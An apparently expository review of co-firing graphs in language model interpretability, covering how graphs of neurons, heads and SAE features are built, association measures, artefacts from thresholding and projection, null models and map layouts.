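# Co-firing graphs in language models: internal organisation or artefact of the method?

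## What a co-firing graph is and what an edge in it could mean

A co-firing graph is a network built from a language model's internal activity. Its nodes are neurons, attention heads, or learned directions called features. An edge joins two nodes that tend to be active on the same text. A large model has hundreds of thousands of these components, too many to inspect one at a time, so researchers use the graph to study clusters, hubs, and regions that some call lobes, after the lobes of the brain.

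The idea of a co-firing graph is older than language models. Neuroscientists have correlated the activity of brain regions since the 1990s, and *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies their statistics to attention heads. *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models* (Weil, Horta and colleagues, 2025) builds on the co-activation graphs that researchers had already made for image-recognition networks.

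The finished graph does not show why an edge is there. One unit may feed the other, so that the edge marks part of the model's mechanism. But if both units react to Python code and the researchers happened to run a lot of Python through the model, the edge mostly reflects the text. The two cases can produce exactly the same numbers, as a worked example below shows.

### The parts of a transformer

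A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The models discussed here are transformers, and the usual terms for their parts come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector goes through a stack of layers, each made of an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and layers pass information to each other only through it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into scores for the next token.

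An attention head takes information from the stream at one token's position and adds it to the stream at another's. An MLP neuron works on one token at a time. It applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, and the resulting activation sets how much of its own fixed direction the neuron adds back to the stream. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears often in this literature, has a 4,096-dimensional stream and 32 layers. Each layer has 32 heads and 14,336 neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads and about 459,000 neurons.

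Reading from the stream and writing to it are both linear operations, apart from a rescaling step. A researcher can therefore multiply the output weights of an early unit by the input weights of a later one to get a single number for the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The heads of one layer run in parallel, and so do its neurons. This means two neurons in the same layer cannot influence each other while the model computes a prediction, so if they fire together, something else must be the cause.

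Neurons are awkward nodes, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise as models needing to represent more features than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to pull the features apart. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that takes an activation vector *x* from the model and computes

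f = σ(Ex + b), then x̂ = Df + d

where training pushes x̂ to match *x* while keeping most entries of *f* at zero. Each entry of *f* is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of the matrix D is that feature's direction. The whole set of columns is the dictionary. Dictionaries are big: in McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, they run from about 16,000 features to a million, with training targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. A transcoder has the same form and a different job. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, so its features describe a computation and not just a state.

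The function σ determines what counts as "firing". TopK SAEs keep the K largest entries and zero the rest. JumpReLU SAEs zero anything below a positive threshold, which they learn separately for each feature. A graph built on SAE features therefore already depends on the SAE's cut-off before its builder chooses any others.

### From activations to a graph

Building a co-firing graph takes seven steps: record activations, apply a firing threshold, count joint firings, normalise the counts, apply an edge threshold, find communities, and draw the graph. Each step involves a choice, and published graphs differ in nearly all of these choices.

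Recording means running text through the model and storing the activation of every unit, and it requires deciding what counts as one observation. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, count over 10 million single tokens in the small model GPT-2. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, count over blocks of 256 tokens, so two features can "co-fire" without ever being active on the same word. They chose this coarse resolution because they want features that go with the same kind of document, but it makes co-firing a much weaker relation.

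The firing threshold turns each activation into a yes or a no. Balcells and colleagues found that maximum activations vary so widely between features that a fixed cut-off would suit some and almost never register others, so they call a feature active when it reaches 20% of its own maximum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, keep the features that rank in the top five at any token of the prompt. Attention heads have no natural "off" state, so Li, Han and colleagues skip the threshold and use the length of the vector that each head writes. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, depart furthest from the other methods. They rank neurons by attribution (activation multiplied by the gradient of the prediction) and take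 the top five per layer, which excludes neurons that are highly active but irrelevant to the next token. Their graph therefore records joint influence rather than joint firing, and its edges are from the start more closely tied to how the model computes its predictions than those of the other graphs.

A later section covers the arithmetic of counting and normalising. The edge threshold then discards weak pairs, partly because there are too many possible pairs to keep them all. Balcells and colleagues' graph of GPT-2's SAE features has about 300,000 nodes and 6 billion possible edges, even though it allows edges only between neighbouring layers.

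Then an algorithm looks for communities, groups of nodes with more edge weight among themselves than to the rest of the graph. Two common algorithms, Louvain and Leiden, can do this by maximising modularity, which is the weight inside the groups minus the weight expected there if the same nodes, with the same total weights, had connected at random. A resolution setting controls whether the result is a few large groups or many small ones. These algorithms also return groups from random graphs, so finding communities is by itself only weak evidence of internal organisation.

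| Study | Units | What counts as firing | Counted over | Which pairs get an edge | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | SAE features, GPT-2 small | at least 20% of the feature's maximum | single tokens | neighbouring layers, similarity of 0.1 or more | Louvain, Leiden |
| Li, Michaud and colleagues | SAE features, one layer of Gemma 2 2B | SAE coefficient above 1 | 256-token blocks | all pairs, weighted | spectral clustering |
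| Deng and colleagues | SAE features, Gemma 2 2B | top five at some token | tokens of one prompt | neighbouring layers, correlation above 0.9 | connected components, after removing features active on over 1% of tokens |
| Li, Han and colleagues | attention heads | no threshold | single tokens | positive correlations, weighted | Louvain |
| Shilov and colleagues | MLP neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | top five per layer by attribution | last token of each prompt | joint count of at least 5, z-score of at least 8 | Leiden |

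Given how little the rows have in common, "the model's co-firing graph" is not a well-defined object. There is one graph per row.

### Two things called projection

The word "projection" appears all over this literature in two unrelated senses, and confusing them leads to real mistakes.

The counting step produces a one-mode projection. The raw record is a table with a row for each unit, a column for each prompt, and a mark wherever a unit fired. The projection keeps only the units and joins any two that fired on the same prompt, much as a list of films and their casts can be turned into a network of actors. This loses information. Three units that are all joined to each other may have fired together on one prompt, or each pair may have fired on a different prompt, and the graph looks the same either way. The projection also creates many edges. Shilov and colleagues take five neurons from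 each of 30 layers, so a single prompt contributes 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs before any threshold is applied.

The other sense is the layout, the placing of nodes on a page. A feature's direction has thousands of coordinates, so methods such as PCA, t-SNE and UMAP reduce them to the two a page allows, with distortions. The resulting positions need not have anything to do with co-firing. In the lobe pictures of Li, Michaud and colleagues, t-SNE places each feature according to its direction in the model's activation space, while the colours come from clusters of co-firing features. The researchers test separately whether the positions and clusters agree. The UMAP map of 16,384 Gemma features that Hussein and colleagues published is a layout coloured by a clustering algorithm. An island on it is a group of points that UMAP put close together, which doesn't imply that there are edges between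 them.

### Measuring the association

A raw joint count says little unless we also know how often each unit fires. Suppose two units fire together on 2,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. If each fires on 10,000 tokens, chance alone would give 10,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 100 joint firings, so 2,000 is twenty times the chance level. If each fires on 200,000 tokens, chance would give 40,000, so 2,000 is only a twentieth of the chance level. Shilov and colleagues make this point about popular neurons, which have high joint counts with all the others.

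Most corrections for it use one of four measures. Here *N* is the number of observations, *a* and *b* are the numbers on which each unit fires, and *c* is the number on which both fire.

- Jaccard similarity: J = c / (a + b − c). Of all the tokens where at least one unit fired, the share where both did.
- Phi coefficient: φ = (Nc − ab) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b)). It is zero when the units are independent and 1 when they always fire together.
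- Pearson correlation: r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²), where *x* and *y* are the activations themselves and the bars mark their averages. On yes-or-no data it equals φ. On raw activations it also takes account of how strongly the units fire.
- z-score against independence: z = (c − ab/N) / s, with s² = ab(N − a)(N − b) / (N²(N − 1)). This is the surplus over the chance count, in units of the standard deviation that chance would produce.

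For the pair whose members each fire on 10,000 tokens and fire together on 2,000, Jaccard is 2,000 / 18,000 = 0.11 and φ is 0.19. The standard deviation *s* is 9.9, so z = 1,900 / 9.9, or about 192.

The association between these two units is weak by Jaccard and φ, since when one fires, the other is silent four times out of five. It looks very strong by the z-score because z equals φ multiplied by √(N − 1), so it depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the association. With ten times as much text at the same rates, φ would stay at 0.19 while z would rise to about 607.

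So the choice of measure determines which edges exist. If the same two units had 1,000 joint firings instead of 2,000, z would be 91, well above a cut-off of 8, but their Jaccard similarity would be 0.05, below a cut-off of 0.1. Even 180 joint firings would be enough for z to reach 8, with a Jaccard similarity below 0.01. Neither rule is wrong, because a z-score cut-off tests whether an association exists, while Jaccard measures how nearly the two units coincide.

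Some measures fail on rare events. The simple matching coefficient, one of five that Li, Michaud and colleagues compare, counts cases where neither feature fires as agreement, along with cases where both do. It gives this pair 0.984, and would give 0.980 to a pair with no association. Other measures suit pairs in which one feature fires much more often than the other. For example, a feature for one narrow topic may fire on 500 tokens, all of them among the 10,000 where a broader feature fires. Jaccard for that pair is only 0.05, although the narrow feature never fires without the broad one. Balcells and colleagues catch such cases with two one-way shares. "Sufficiency" is how often the later feature fires given that the earlier one did, and "necessity" is how often the earlier feature fired given that the later one does. Shilov and colleagues use both words for the results of switching neurons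 off, which is a different kind of evidence.

The formula that gives z = 192 treats tokens as independent draws, but they aren't, because neighbouring tokens come from the same sentence. If firings came in bursts, so that every ten tokens carried only as much information as one independent token, z would drop to about 61, which is still far too large for the association to be due to chance.

But it doesn't show where the association comes from. Suppose that computer code makes up 5% of the text, or 50,000 tokens, and that both units fire only on code. Each fires on one code token in five, and within code they fire independently. The expected number of joint firings is 10,000 × 10,000 / 50,000 = 2,000. These counts match those of the worked pair, so the Jaccard, the φ and the z of 192 are also the same. When the expected count is calculated within code alone, the surplus is zero.

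### Four readings of an edge

Interpretability researchers also draw graphs of circuits, whose edges have a firmer meaning. A circuit is a small part of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), its edges represent the flow of information between components through the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines them as directed, weighted edges that capture causal influence and can change with the input. A co-firing edge usually has no direction. It averages over a whole corpus and records only that two things were active together. Such an edge could mean any of four things.

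1. *Drive*: one unit causes the other to fire, directly or through units in between.
2. *Common work*: both units contribute to the same computation, with no link from one to the other.
3. *Shared text*: both units respond to the same text, or to the same upstream signal, and have nothing further to do with each other.
4. *Procedure*: the edge comes from the counting, the thresholds, the choice of units or some other step in building the graph.

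Drive and common work are the functional readings of an edge, meaning that under either one the graph would show how the model is organised. Other papers use "functional" more loosely. Li, Han and colleagues follow neuroscience in calling any correlation of activity "functional connectivity", and the "functional lobes" of Li, Michaud and colleagues are groups of features that fire in the same documents. In both cases, shared text alone could produce the measured pattern.

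Co-firing counts alone cannot show that one unit drives another. The most direct test is to take inputs on which both units fire, set the earlier unit to zero, hold everything else constant, and see whether the later one changes. Balcells and colleagues frame the question this way. They concede that two correlated features could fire through unrelated mechanisms, but think it more plausible that the earlier feature triggers the later one. A large virtual weight between the units is also evidence of drive. It shows that the units are connected, but not that the connection has any effect on real text, and it misses influence that passes through a third unit. Two neurons in the same layer, or two features of one single-layer SAE, cannot drive each other, so no edge in a graph built from one such SAE can mean drive.

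One feature can also drive another without the model computing anything between them. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so SAEs trained on neighbouring layers may each contain a feature for the same unchanged direction. Zeroing the first feature would then silence the second, and the edge between them would pass an ablation test.

If two units contribute to the same computation, removing both should change the model's prediction on the prompts where they co-fire, and should change it more than removing two random units of the same kind. Removing only one should not change the other's activation, and may not change the prediction either. Shilov and colleagues describe a group of neurons that behaves like "redundant voting", in which losing any one member hardly matters, so a test that removed one unit at a time would have missed the group.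 A co-firing graph is most useful if its edges have this meaning, because no weight connects such units and a search of the weights alone would miss them.

If shared text causes an edge, the edge should weaken or vanish within a single kind of text, as in the code example, and change when the corpus changes. Researchers can subtract a common cause if it is a measurable signal inside the model. Li, Han and colleagues regard common input as the dominant artefact for attention heads, because every head in a layer reads a stream that all the earlier layers have written. They correct for it with partial correlation, which removes from each head's activity whatever the overall size of the stream predicts, then correlates the remainders. If two heads each correlate at 0.7 with the size of the stream and at 0.5 with each other, their partial correlation is 0.02, and the edge disappears. This corrects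 only for the signal that was measured, so two heads that both react to legal prose will keep their edge if legal prose does not change the size of the stream.

An edge of this kind can still be useful for studying the text itself. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds co-occurrence graphs at the scale of a textbook's sentences, paragraphs and chapters, and states that such a graph "answers a corpus question" about what a given feature tends to appear with.

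A null model can test whether edges are products of the procedure. It is a version of the data in which every unit keeps its own firing rate but any real association is removed. If the scrambled data yield as many edges as the real data, the edges are not evidence of real association. An online post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, reports this result for edges that appeared in only one of its repeated samples. An edge is also probably a product of the settings if it disappears on fresh text from the same source, or when the firing threshold moves from 20% to 25% of the maximum.

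More than one reading of the same edge can be true, and often will be. Suppose an early neuron detects an opening bracket, and a later neuron that takes its input from the first raises the probability of a closing bracket. The early neuron drives the later one, and both help close the bracket. Both also fire mainly in code, so much of their joint count would remain without the connection, and a slightly stricter threshold might have deleted the edge. A mechanism can therefore exist even when the text explains part of an association, but the association is no longer evidence for it. Finding out whether it exists requires examining the weights and running interventions.

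## Structure that counting and thresholding create on their own

A language model whose units fire at random and independently of one another has no circuits. The steps described above would still turn its activity into a graph, which could have tight clusters, a few hubs with far more edges than the rest, and communities with a high modularity score. Most of the relevant mathematics comes from studies of film casts, company boards and brain scans. It also applies to language models because it depends on how researchers build the graph, not on what the nodes are.

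### Every prompt adds a complete cluster

A prompt with *d* active units adds d(d − 1)/2 edges to the one-mode projection, as Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021) point out in *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone*. Fifty active units therefore add 1,225 edges, which form a complete cluster containing 19,600 triangles, regardless of why the units were active.

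The standard measure of this is the clustering coefficient. It takes all the cases where one unit has edges to two others, and gives the share in which those two also have an edge to each other. In an ordinary random graph it equals the density, the share of possible edges that exist. Projections behave differently, as Newman, Strogatz and Watts (2001), in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, worked out. If firings fall on units and prompts at random, the coefficient is

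C = 1 / (μ + 1)

where μ is the average number of prompts on which a unit fires. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 features, and researchers run 4,000 prompts that each activate about 50 of them. Then μ is 2 and C is about a third. The average feature has only about 100 neighbours, so an ordinary random graph with as many edges would have a coefficient of 0.001. The projection is over 300 times more clustered, with every feature assigned at random.

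Adding prompts lowers the clustering coefficient C at first. When each feature fires on nine prompts, C is a tenth. But more prompts also connect more pairs of features, and once every pair has shared at least one prompt, all possible edges exist and C is 1.

Newman and colleagues also compared their random projections with real data. For the boards of large American companies, the formula predicted a clustering coefficient of 0.590 among directors, and the real value was 0.588. Sitting on the same boards therefore accounts for practically all of the clustering, without any need for friendships or cliques. For film actors the formula predicted 0.084 and the real value was 0.199, and for physicists it predicted 0.192 and the real value was 0.452. Shared films and papers don't fully explain the clustering in those networks, perhaps because scientists also introduce their collaborators to each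 other. A clustered co-firing graph needs the same comparison with a random projection before anyone interprets it.

### Units that fire often become hubs

Because the chance count ab/N grows with both units' firing rates, a threshold on raw joint counts turns frequent units into hubs.

Suppose that 10 units each fire on 2,000 of 10,000 tokens, and another 990 units each fire on 200, all independently. The expected joint count is 400 for two frequent units, 40 for a frequent and a rare one, and 4 for two rare ones. With an edge threshold of 35 joint firings, each frequent unit gets edges to the other nine and to more than 800 of the rare units, while no two rare units share an edge. The difference in firing rates alone produces a graph that looks like a system with ten coordinators.

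Most neighbours of such a hub also have no edges to each other. This pattern is not enough to establish that the hub connects specialised groups, because *A simple bipartite graph projection model for clustering in networks* (2020) shows that projection alone can produce both very uneven numbers of edges and low clustering around the best-connected nodes.

Normalising the counts helps if the measure corrects for firing rates, which φ does but Jaccard similarity does not. For two independent units that each fire on a share *p* of tokens, the expected Jaccard similarity is about p / (2 − p). Two units that each fire on 20% of tokens therefore score about 0.11 by chance, while two that each fire on 2% score about 0.01. A cut-off of 0.1 would connect the frequent pair but not the rare one.

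### A worked example with 1,000 random units

Hubs can appear even when all units have the same firing rate. Take 1,000 units and 10,000 tokens, and on each token choose 50 units at random to be active.

The chance that both units in a given pair are active on a given token is (50 × 49) / (1,000 × 999), or 0.00245, so the expected number of joint firings is 24.5. Counts for individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 4.9. An edge threshold of 35 is more than two standard deviations above the average, but about 2.7% of the 499,500 pairs still reach it by chance. The graph therefore has about 13,400 edges, or an average of 27 per unit, when it should have none.

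The edges are also spread very unevenly. A unit fires on 500 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 22. A unit that fires on 544 tokens has an expected joint count of 26.7 with each other unit and ends up with about 65 edges, while one that fires on 456 tokens ends up with about 7. A difference of a fifth in firing becomes a ninefold difference in edges because the threshold is in the tail of the distribution, where a small shift in the average greatly changes the number of pairs that pass it.

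Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, studied this effect in general. In their model, the strength of the association between nodes *i* and *j* is

W_ij = √(1 − 2ρ) · Y_ij + √ρ · (Z_i + Z_j)

where every Y and Z is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Y belongs to the pair, and Z is a node's general tendency to score high. The number ρ is the correlation between two strengths that share a node. The researchers then keep every pair above a threshold. For ρ above zero, the resulting graphs have heavy-tailed edge counts (a few nodes with very many edges), large numbers of triangles and short paths between nodes. Both ingredients are necessary for the heavy tail. If one adds up a node's strengths without thresholding, the totals follow a plain bell curve, and if ρ is zero the graph is an ordinary random one.

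In the worked example, a ρ of only 0.046 is enough to make the number of edges per unit spread about three times as widely as in a random graph of the same density. The clustering coefficient rises much less, from 0.027 to about 0.04. In Cantwell and colleagues' model, clustering fades as the number of nodes grows, and no communities form. Thresholding of this kind therefore explains hubs well, but strong clustering has to come from the projection, the correlations or real organisation.

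### Why high correlations come in triangles

Graphs built on correlations have an extra source of triangles, because three correlations restrict each other. For units A, B and C, the determinant of the table of their correlations cannot be negative. If it were, some weighted sum of the three activations would have a negative variance. Written out, this means

1 + 2·r_AB·r_BC·r_AC − r_AB² − r_BC² − r_AC² ≥ 0

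Solving for r_AC gives a range of allowed values, and its lower end is

r_AC ≥ r_AB·r_BC − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

If r_AB and r_BC are both 0.9, then r_AC is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. Geometrically, a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, after subtracting their averages. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so A and C can be at most about 52 degrees apart, and the cosine of 52 degrees is 0.62.

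In a graph with an edge threshold of 0.6, two edges with correlations of 0.9 that meet at a unit always close a triangle. This guarantee disappears quickly at lower values, and two correlations of 0.7 allow the third to be slightly negative. However, the third correlation is usually well above its minimum. If A and C are related only through B, their correlation is the product of the other two, or 0.81 when both are 0.9. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, a comparison of methods for recovering networks, cites work by Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore, who found that correlations between neighbours are in practice much higher than this minimum.

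Balcells and colleagues and Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing edges only between neighbouring layers, which makes triangles impossible. Their graphs can still contain long chains, and the correlation guaranteed between the two ends of a chain falls as the chain gets longer. Three consecutive edges with correlations of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of only 0.22 between the ends, and four do not guarantee a positive correlation. Deng and colleagues group features into connected components, sets in which every feature can be reached from every other along edges, so two features in the same component may have very little to do with each other.

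Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, measured how far correlation distorts a network whose true connections are known. They simulated 100 nodes, with about a tenth of the possible pairs connected at random, for 300 time steps. Then they correlated the nodes' activity and chose the threshold so that the correlation graph had the same density as the true network. The clustering coefficient was 0.11 in the true network and 0.24 in the correlation graph, while the average path was about the same length in both (2.2 and 2.3 steps). A network with short paths and high clustering is called "small-world", a pattern that researchers often associate with efficient organisation. The true connections were arranged at random, so the small-world pattern came from the correlations.

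### Fixed-value and fixed-density thresholds

There are two common ways to set an edge threshold. A fixed-value threshold keeps every pair above a chosen value, such as a correlation of 0.5, so the number of edges can vary from graph to graph. A fixed-density threshold keeps a chosen share of the pairs, such as the strongest 2%, so the cut-off can vary instead.

The choice between a fixed value and a fixed density matters most when researchers compare graphs, for example of two models or of one model before and after training. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reviews the problems brain researchers have had with both methods when comparing patients with healthy people. Under a fixed value, one graph can end up with more edges than the other. Extra edges by themselves raise clustering and shorten paths, so a difference in the strength of correlation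 can look like a difference in organisation. Under a fixed density, the graph with weaker correlations has to include weaker pairs, which are more likely to be noise. A fixed density also hides any real difference in overall strength, since a density of 2% would connect 2% of pairs even in a model with no associations.

Neither method can separate direct connections from indirect ones. Masuda and colleagues give an example in which A and C interact only through B. If the correlations are 0.7 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and 0.4 for A and C, a threshold of 0.5 correctly removes only the edge between A and C. But if a second trio has direct correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 and an indirect one of 0.2, the same threshold removes all three edges. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the two direct edges in the second trio, but it also restores the false edge between A and C in the first.

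Keeping the correlations as edge weights preserves information that a yes-or-no cut loses, but the indirect associations remain. A maximal spanning tree needs no threshold. It adds the strongest pairs one at a time and skips any that would close a loop. For 1,000 units it always has 999 edges and no triangles, so the method also partly determines the graph's shape in advance.

### Communities in random graphs

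For a graph with *L* edges, the modularity that Louvain and Leiden try to maximise is

M = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups, *l* is the number of edges inside a group, and *d* is the total number of edge ends attached to its members. A grouping chosen at random scores about zero. The best grouping of a random graph can score far above that, as Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed.

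Their example is a random graph of 200 nodes, in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge. If the graph is split at random into seven groups, each will contain about 8 edges. But there are so many ways to split it that one of them will typically have about 36 edges inside each group, giving a modularity of about 0.5. The algorithm works correctly when it finds this split, since the groups do have more edges inside them than average. But the groups have no cause, and another random graph generated the same way would have different ones.

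For a random graph of *S* nodes with *k* edges each on average, Guimerà and colleagues give the approximation

M ≈ (1 − 2/√S) · (2/k)^(2/3)

The score rises as the graph gets sparser. A random graph as dense as the worked example, which uses a threshold of 35, would score about 0.17. Raising the threshold to 40 leaves about 1,240 edges, and a random graph that sparse would score about 0.8. A researcher who raises the threshold to remove noise will therefore see communities appear to sharpen even when the data contain none.

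These figures are for graphs without hubs. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* extends the calculation to graphs with any distribution of edges per node, so hub-heavy graphs also have a baseline, without which a modularity score is hard to interpret.

### What more text removes

Whether running more text through the model solves the problem depends on the threshold rule. Suppose the worked example had 100,000 tokens instead of 10,000.

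Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens makes the result much worse if the cut-off is fixed at 35 joint firings, because the expected count rises to 245 and every pair gets an edge. The result gets much better if the cut-off is a fixed value of φ. At 10,000 tokens, two units that fire 500 times each and share 35 firings have a φ of 0.021, and the standard deviation of φ around zero is about 0.01. At 100,000 tokens the standard deviation is 0.003, so a cut-off of 0.021 is more than six standard deviations from zero and no edges should survive.

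More text changes almost nothing if the graph's density is fixed. If the researcher keeps the top 2.7% of pairs by joint count, the cut-off moves to about 276, and about 13,400 meaningless edges remain. The hubs also remain, because ρ is 0.046 regardless of the number of tokens. The chance level of modularity depends on the number of units and edges, so it doesn't change either.

The triangles that correlation creates fade with more data if the units are truly independent. Two chance correlations of 0.02, for example, raise the third by only 0.0004, which is lost in the noise. When units have real but randomly arranged connections, the triangles remain however much data is collected. Hlinka and colleagues calculated the exact correlations that their system would have with unlimited data and still found excess clustering.

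More text can even strengthen an artefact. Suppose half of the tokens activate 90 random units and the other half activate 10. The average is still 50, and each unit still fires on about 5% of tokens. Most joint firings now happen on the tokens with 90 active units, which raises the expected count for a pair from 24.5 to 40.5 per 10,000 tokens. The usual formula gives a chance count of 25, so the average pair has a z-score of 3.3. With 100,000 tokens the z-score is about 10, and most pairs in the graph would pass nearly any z-score test. The firings are indeed not independent, but only because some tokens activate more units than others. Shilov and colleagues, whose cut-off is a z-score of 8, avoid this problem because they take the same number of neurons from every prompt.

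### Null models and what each holds fixed

Instead of collecting more data, researchers can better estimate what chance alone would produce by using null models. Each null model randomises one thing and holds others fixed, so a difference between the real graph and the null can only be due to something the null did not hold fixed.

| Null model | What it randomises | What it holds fixed | Main weakness |
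|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fill | the table of units by prompts | total number of firings | ignores differences between units and between prompts |
| Fixed rows | the same table | how often each unit fires | ignores busy prompts |
| Fixed columns | the same table | how many units each prompt activates | ignores frequent units |
| Fixed rows and columns, exact | the same table | both totals | slow on large tables |
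| Fixed rows and columns, on average | the same table | both totals, on average only | finds fewer real edges at the same significance level |
| Matched covariance | the covariance matrix | the overall distribution of its values, and the tendency to form triangles | distorts path lengths |
| Shuffled input | the activations | depends on the direction of the shuffle | may break bursts or firing rates along with the associations |
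| Degree-preserving rewiring | the finished graph | each unit's number of edges | destroys triangles that the method itself creates |

The five models at the top come from Neal and colleagues, who call them bipartite because they work on the original table before projection. Projection loses the number of units each prompt activated. The z-score formula given earlier is another form of the fixed-rows model, so busy tokens distort its results.

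The effect of fixing column totals as well as row totals depends on the data. In random tables of 100 rows and 100 columns, Neal and colleagues compared the edges kept by the fixed-rows test with those kept when both totals are fixed. The two sets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.86 when the column totals varied mildly around a typical value, and 0.19 when a few columns were much fuller than the rest. A TopK SAE activates the same number of features on every token, so counts over single tokens are close to the case with mild variation. Counts from a JumpReLU SAE may not be, because the number of active features can vary from token to token.

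The documentation of *backbone* (2019), an R package, describes the exact version with both totals fixed. This method repeatedly shuffles the table while preserving all row and column totals, projects each shuffled table, and records how often the shuffled count for a pair is at least as high as the real one. In the documentation's example from the US Senate, Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren sponsored 98 bills together, significantly more than in 1,000 shuffles.

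A thousand shuffles are too few for a large co-firing graph. If a test lets through 2.5% of chance pairs, the 499,500 pairs of the worked example yield up to 12,500 false edges. To keep the chance of any false edge below 5%, each edge needs a p-value of about one in ten million or less, which takes more than ten million shuffles to measure. The version that fixes the totals only on average needs no shuffling, because it calculates a probability for each cell of the table. Neal and colleagues computed a million such probabilities in 0.026 seconds. But this version is a stricter test. In their data on which firms have offices in which cities, Milan and Paris share 26 firms, which is significant under the exact model (p = 0.003) but not quite under the average one (p = 0.028, with a cut-off of 0.025).

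Correlation graphs need different nulls because activations are not yes-or-no entries. *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (2018) argues that the null has to respect the constraints on a correlation matrix, which produce high clustering even in random data. In *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, Hosseini and Kesler (2013) tested three nulls (degree-preserving rewiring, matched covariance and shuffled input) on brain scans of 28 survivors of childhood leukaemia and 31 healthy children and adolescents. The choice of null changed how small-world the brain networks appeared and, at higher densities, which group had the higher small-world value. They concluded that none of the three nulls is perfect.

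Their shuffle moved values around within each person's scan. The equivalent for a language model is to shuffle activations among the units on each token, which preserves how many units fire on that token but erases differences in firing rate between units. Shuffling each unit's activations across tokens instead preserves its firing rate but erases differences in how many units fire on each token. Researchers who report a "shuffled baseline" should say which shuffle they used.

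Degree-preserving rewiring is the easiest null model to run because it needs only the finished graph. The algorithm picks two edges, A–B and C–D, replaces them with A–D and C–B, and repeats this until the graph is well mixed. Every unit keeps its number of edges, but the swaps break up the triangles that projection and correlation create, so the real graph looks unusually clustered by comparison even when it isn't. When Hlinka and colleagues used this null model on their randomly connected systems, the false small-world effect weakened but did not disappear.

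Rewiring is better suited to testing whether hubs alone explain a result. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied transformers trained on the activity of genes in cells, using a degree-preserving null to test whether attention between two genes reveals that one regulates the other. The observed AUROC, the chance that a real pair ranks above a false one, was 0.76, and the null reached 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5, so nearly three quarters of the apparent signal came from some genes having more connections than others. In a separate test of predicting which genes would change after researchers suppressed a given gene, attention scores reached 0.70, while the variance of each gene's activity, which involves no pairs, reached 0.88.

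A threshold sweep is a weaker check because it only rebuilds the graph from the same data at many cut-offs. Masuda and colleagues describe a study of children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder that did this for every correlation threshold from 0.05 to 0.5. They also cover persistent homology, which tracks the thresholds at which each component or loop appears and disappears. A sweep exposes findings that depend on one particular cut-off, but it does not remove the hubs in the worked example, which are present at cut-offs of 30, 35 and 40 joint firings.

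## What two- and three-dimensional maps add or distort

Null models and threshold sweeps test the numbers in a co-firing graph, but most people see the graph as a picture. To draw it, a program must assign every unit a position, and those positions can mislead even when every edge is correct.

### How four methods place a unit

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and uses the two as axes. The map is a projection of the data onto these axes, so distances can shrink but never grow. Groups that are separated on the map are therefore also separated in the full data, but groups that overlap on the map may be far apart along a third axis. The map can leave out much of the variance. When de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional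 data*, mapped 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model, the two PCA axes held 6.6% of the variance.

t-SNE gives up on most distances and tries to keep neighbours together. For each point *i*, it converts the distances to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the original distance between *i* and *j*. The program adjusts each width σ_i until every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. On the map, a pair's share is proportional to 1 / (1 + distance²). The program then moves the points in small steps to reduce the KL divergence, which measures how much the map's shares differ from the original ones.

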